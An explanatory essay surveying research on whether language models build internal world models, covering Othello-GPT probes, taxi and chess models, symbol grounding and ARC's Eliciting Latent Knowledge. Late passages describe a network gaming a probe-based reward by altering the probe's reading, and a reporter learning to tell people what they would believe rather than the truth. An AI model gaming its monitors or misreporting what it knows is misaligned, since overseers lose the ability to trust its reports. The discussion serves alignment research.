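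Karkada and colleagues prove that, when there are many words, the entries rise and fall like waves along the road. Slow waves put the words in rough order, and faster waves add detail. For a cycle such as the months of the year, the two slowest waves together form a circle. To test this on real geography, they calculated the patterns that should appear if the association between two US states depended only on the distance between their centres. The main patterns in word embeddings and in a large language model's activations looked much like the calculated ones, though the proofs cover only word embeddings.

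This supports Marcus, since counting words is enough to produce a map. But the counts have this pattern only because of where the towns really are. Another experiment by Karkada and colleagues strengthens this second reading. They deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the effect of the time of year on many other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, while "beach" appears more with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, whereas number words such as "one" and "seven" did not help. The embeddings had recovered the time of year from the many small differences it causes in word use.

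The two readings are compatible. The network gets its map from word statistics, which contain one because they reflect geography. The map is weak evidence that Llama-2's layers do something beyond counting, but it does show that even a very simple learner can pick up geography from text.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues, discussed in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), partly answers Davis's question about use. They pushed a network's activations for a city away from the position implied by its true coordinates, and the network became significantly worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in. So something the probe reads affects the network's answers. But the network could complete those sentences from a country label alone, so the experiment does not show that it uses distances or directions.

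### What the Othello probes add

Othello allows a cleaner test of whether a network learns a model of the world, because the input is only a list of moves. Garg's baseline uses a summary of the moves that records which player placed a disc on each tile and how long ago, but ignores every later change of colour (a flip). It is right for 80% of tiles when the labels are black, white and empty.

The linear probe for those labels scored 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. A nonlinear probe scored 89%, which is 45% of the headroom. That share is a lower bound because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original study did. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, or 92% of the headroom. A linear probe can therefore recover almost all of the effect of the flips in that encoding, and the board edits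 described earlier show that the network's predictions depend on it. Othello-GPT's board representation meets the learned and causal conditions much more convincingly than Llama-2's map does.

The result also appears in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that matches features to the board without labelled examples.

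*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tests whether a network's representation of the board depends on the move labels. The researchers trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled tile labels. The directions for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" in the two games initially looked unrelated, but after a single rotation at each layer their similarity was 0.98, against 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. When the researchers fed the network ordinary games and rotated its activations partway through, its predictions for the scrambled game were nearly perfect. The network had evidently built the same representation of the board from two unrelated sets of labels.

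### Shortcuts, fragments and illegal moves

A network can represent the board accurately and still use that information piecemeal. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity from the state of the board, using decision trees at most four yes-or-no questions deep. In layer 5, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical one becomes active when a particular diagonal line of discs makes a particular move legal. The remaining neurons probably take part in computations that no short rule describes.

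To check that such neurons matter, Singh and colleagues switched off the ones tied to a given pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons do roughly what the rules describe, but in most positions other mechanisms keep the move's probability up.

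Most of these rules take "mine", "theirs" and "empty" as inputs, so they are not an alternative to the world model. Othello's own rule for legal moves also amounts to a long list of patterns, one for each tile, direction and length of line. But the findings are evidence against the idea that the network applies one general procedure everywhere. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT also relies on brittle heuristics, and allow that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour.

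Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged networks by their outputs alone. They first showed why a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Their own tests go beyond the next move and compare the continuations a network allows after two sequences of moves. The continuations should be the same if both sequences lead to the same state, and different if they lead to different states.

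The Othello network trained on random games passed these tests, while one trained on championship games failed. Networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan also failed. The turns they predicted were legal nearly 100% of the time, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from their outputs contained impossible streets and flyovers. The networks' routes also failed when the researchers forced detours.

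Chess models have similar weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 of them and tested them against opponents that used only legal moves to try to provoke illegal replies. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Yet the strongest opponent provoked an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on ten million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

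In chess, an opponent that tried to confuse the board probe usually did worse than one that moved at random. For the model trained on ten million random games, about 86% of the illegal moves that the probe-confusing opponent provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe read. The network broke the rules even though the probe could read the position. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the probed board has no causal role in most of their models. However, they probed only the last layer, where the network has already mostly chosen its move. The Othello edits began several layers earlier, so the chess result does not show that the middle layers ignore the board.

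In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a comparable gap between map and behaviour in the taxi network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks. From its activations, they could identify 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the network's record of the taxi's position, moving it to an intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the next move led there. It did in at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, which is evidence that the network uses the map.

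Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to interference between the network's representations of 4,516 intersections, which it stores as overlapping directions in a small part of its activation space. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far off, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Training almost never included this situation. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 80% in a typical kind of failure. They also re-examined 146 of the test's pairs of routes that end at the same place. The activations identified the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

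## What each side infers about what training can reach

The two sides draw different conclusions even when a network contains an accurate internal model and uses it, as the taxi network did even while it made illegal turns. Interpretability researchers tend to infer that learning to predict data well can give a network internal variables that track the hidden state behind the data. The linguists hold that a learner given only form can acquire at most the reflection of meaning that the text contains. They disagree partly about what makes an internal state represent something, and partly about which facts training encourages a network to track.

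### What makes an internal map about the world

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks when a match between activations and the world amounts to representation. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would not be representing asteroids.

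Williams therefore adds two conditions. The network's later computations must respond to the internal relations, and the match with the outside relations must help explain why the network succeeds at its task. For the first condition he cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who studied how language models name capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list while the model was processing other countries produced "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". Often the addition only moved the right capital up the ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

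The condition about success depends on the network's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw". A network whose task is to predict text would still succeed with "Warsaw", but one whose task is to answer questions correctly would fail. Williams identifies the task by what training selected for. Next-word training favours probable words, whether or not they are true. Training on human ratings favours answers because people judge them honest and helpful, so in his view it gives the network a task that concerns the world.

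A network trained only on prediction might use a model of the world as an intermediate step. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could find the right capital and then alter the answer. Alternatively, it could rely entirely on which words tend to appear together. Williams suggests testing this with cases where the facts differ from word use. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers would shift the activations towards the true relations, then towards the statistical ones, and see which shift improves the predictions more. Chen and colleagues, who pushed a city's activations away from its true coordinates, did not make this comparison. They also scored the networks on true answers, although the networks had been trained only to predict text. Williams concludes that a text-only network could represent the world, but that nobody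 has yet shown that one does.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more confident. A model encounters many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages, and it can predict better if one internal feature responds to all of them. Templeton and colleagues found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that any good predictor will have internal variables that correlate with the process behind its data, and that a variable correlated with the bridge need not be about the bridge. They answer that this feature also affects what the model does. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, though such an extreme setting shows little about how the model ordinarily uses the feature. The model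 also accepts images, which puts it outside the linguists' thesis.

The answer may also depend on which kind of meaning is at issue. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential meaning, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, from referential meaning, which connects them to things. An internal map is good evidence of inferential meaning, but it does not answer Harnad's (2025) argument in *Language writ large* that language models completely lack the sensory and bodily capacities people use to connect words to their referents.

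### Using a map and making one

Even if a network's activations are about the world, the phrase "world model" can suggest abilities that nobody has tested. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes. They give identical answers to every question about those places. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections between six places in a new environment. One builds a new map from the reports, and the other keeps its old one. No test on the original map would have revealed this difference.

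Wu applies the point to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023) called Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models build world models. Ng felt comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent. Wu accepts this if it means that the network has a board representation and uses it to predict moves. But the experiments don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Wu's argument limits what we can credit to the trained network, but it doesn't count against the claim that training can build variables for hidden facts, since the board representation came from training.

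### The code and photograph cases

Later experiments closely resembled Bender and Koller's two narrower cases. In one, a learner sees code without inputs or outputs. In the other, it sees text and photographs with nothing to connect them.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Jin and Rinard trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text showed several pairs of starting and final grids, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. Probes could still read the intermediate states from the model's activations, and did so more accurately as the model's training went on. To check whether the probes were running the programs themselves, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, worked out the grids that would result, and trained new probes to read those grids from the same activations.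 The new probes did worse, so the activations must carry something specific to the commands' real meanings.

This is evidence that next-word training can teach a network what code does. But every program came with input-output examples, so this differs from the test Bender and Koller described. They could call the examples partial grounding, as they did with unit tests.

Some attempts to match words with images come closer to the linguists' conditions because they use patterns of similarity instead of paired data. Suppose a text model places "cat" near "dog", "horse" a little further from both, and "truck" far from all three. If an image model arranges four groups of pictures in the same way, the outlying group probably shows trucks. The method could still confuse cats with dogs, but more categories would give it more distances to compare.

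*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many such studies. Schnaus and colleagues used no known word-image pairs and classified 51.1% of images correctly on a benchmark with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. Aho and colleagues gave their program some known pairs, then had it match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, where guessing would get 50%. Schnaus and colleagues' result counts against the linguists' assumption that separate collections of text and photographs contain nothing to connect them. But the linguists' test required counting the jumping dogs in a picture, which is much harder than sorting pictures into ten categories.

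Ramidi and Scharp suggest that an octopus with a camera could work out what the islanders' words refer to by trying many ways of lining up his images with their language. He could then picture a coconut without having seen one. This replies to the photograph case, but it gives the octopus more than text. They also reject the view that such matches reveal the fundamental structure of reality, because "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese embeddings even though dragons don't exist. They attribute the matches to patterns in human experience that both texts and images reflect, though they allow that the methods for computing embeddings may create some of the similarity.

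In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a network learns to link words to what they refer to when its training data pair speech with scenes. They trained networks on transcripts of speech to children, with notes on what was happening. A word such as "book" had one label in the notes and an unrelated label in the speech. The networks learned to expect the spoken word after the matching note, and simple co-occurrence statistics could not fully explain the effect. The result is compatible with Bender and Koller's thesis because the pairing in the data supplied what they said text lacks.

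Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports on a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about whether chatbots really understand. In *LLMs for language and reasoning*, the abstract of a summer-term talk, Koller (2026) writes that language models seem to encode unprecedented amounts of knowledge about the world, although it is faulty and inconsistent. He still maintains that the way they are trained "cannot, in principle" lead to human-level language understanding. "Human-level" makes this a weaker claim than the one he and Bender made in 2020, and a network could have a good internal map without contradicting it. The abstract does not discuss probes or Othello.

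### Present, used and favoured by training

People on both sides sometimes fail to distinguish three claims about a hidden fact: that a network's activations contain it, that the network's output depends on it, and that training favours tracking it even where the data are misleading. Probes test the first claim and interventions test the second, but neither shows what training would favour where the data are misleading.

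The Othello experiments support the claims about presence and dependence for the network trained on random games, but they cannot support the claim about misleading data because every move in those games was legal. If a scorekeeper had sometimes written down the wrong square, training would have rewarded the network for predicting those mistakes. The network might still have tracked the real board, but only as far as this helped it predict the written record.

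Li and colleagues' championship network shows how much the result depends on the training data. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, whereas the random-game network's almost never was. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of tiles, more than five times the error rate for the random-game network but well below that for an untrained one, so the championship network does represent the board, though less accurately. It was trained to predict strong players' moves and was never rewarded for winning, so its errors don't show that learning to win makes a network neglect the board. It also had only about 112,000 training games, far fewer than the random-game network. Either the shortage of games or the way experts play could explain the difference.

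Researchers who discussed these results disagreed about what would happen if a system were trained on reward. Such a system needs to model only what affects its reward. In an extreme case, if a version of Othello had a button marked "win", the best policy would be to press it on the first move, and a system that learned this would not need to represent the board. Chess endgame tables are a real example, since they give perfect moves but contain nothing that looks like a concept of chess.

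The reply is that developers stop training large networks long before they reach the best possible policy. A general model that has learned about the world from text would probably keep most of that knowledge if it were then trained to control a robot. A smaller model trained to copy the large one at a single job might lose much more. The championship network can't settle this disagreement because it was not rewarded for winning during training.

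### Pointing a system at hidden facts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons for pessimism about whether humanity will survive advanced AI. In item 19, he writes that no known way of training with loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards can make something inside a system point at particular objects and events in its environment. In his view, developers can specify only fairly shallow functions of the inputs and rewards. He allows that a system might end up with goals about its environment by accident, and thinks something like this happened to people.

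Othello-GPT does not refute this. Its board representation developed because it helped with prediction, without anyone specifying it or making it the network's goal. The probing results do count against the stronger claim that training on data can produce only shallow functions of the input. They also suggest a reply to Yudkowsky. If a network already represents a hidden fact, developers could find the representation with a probe and reward the network based on the probe's reading. But the network could then earn its reward by changing the reading without changing the fact, and developers would need correct labels to train the probe.

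Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center examined the problem of labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine a vault that contains a diamond, and a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict the footage well, the network may have to track where the diamond really is. Its developers train a reporter, a component that answers questions from the network's activations, using people's answers as the labels. They want the reporter to convey what the network's activations encode about the vault, but it may instead learn to say what a person watching the footage would believe.

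| Situation | Is the diamond there, according to the network's knowledge? | According to a person watching the footage? |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | yes | yes |
| Theft in plain view | no | no |
| Theft with a faked image | no | yes |

The two reporters differ only when the image is fake. If the training data contains no fakes, the labels cannot distinguish between the reporters. If it contains fakes that fool the people who write the labels, training favours the wrong reporter. The Othello probes avoided this problem because a program calculated the correct board for every position. Training on human ratings still has the problem, since raters can reward only what they believe to be true. This weakens Williams's suggestion that ratings give a network the task of tracking the facts.

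One reply is to train a simple reporter, such as a linear probe, only on labels that people are sure of, and hope that it generalises correctly to the difficult cases. Although a linear probe is too simple to work out what a human observer would think, a network that has learned to predict human writing may already represent what people believe, and the probe could read that as easily as it reads the truth.

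Experiments with truth probes show that such generalisation can work across subjects. Garg reports that Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that linear probes can distinguish true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one set of statements also works on others. Garg calculated a floor for these probes, which is the score a predictor can reach using only the characters and words in each statement. When training and test statements both compare numbers, the floor is already 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there is little evidence about the network. Transfer to another subject is a better test, because a text-based predictor trained on number comparisons gets only 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translation, no better than chance, while the probes reach 0.97.

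The probes also transfer to negated statements. "Paris is not in Japan" is true even though the two places have little to do with each other, so a probe that only detected whether the words belong together would get it wrong. After training on ordinary and negated statements about cities, the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99 on negated translations, where the floor was 0.50. So the probes detect something that several subjects share and that isn't apparent from the wording.

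The network could be representing truth or what people generally accept as true. Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words don't distinguish the two, because informed people get them right. To tell them apart, researchers would need statements that most people get wrong but that the network has enough evidence to get right.
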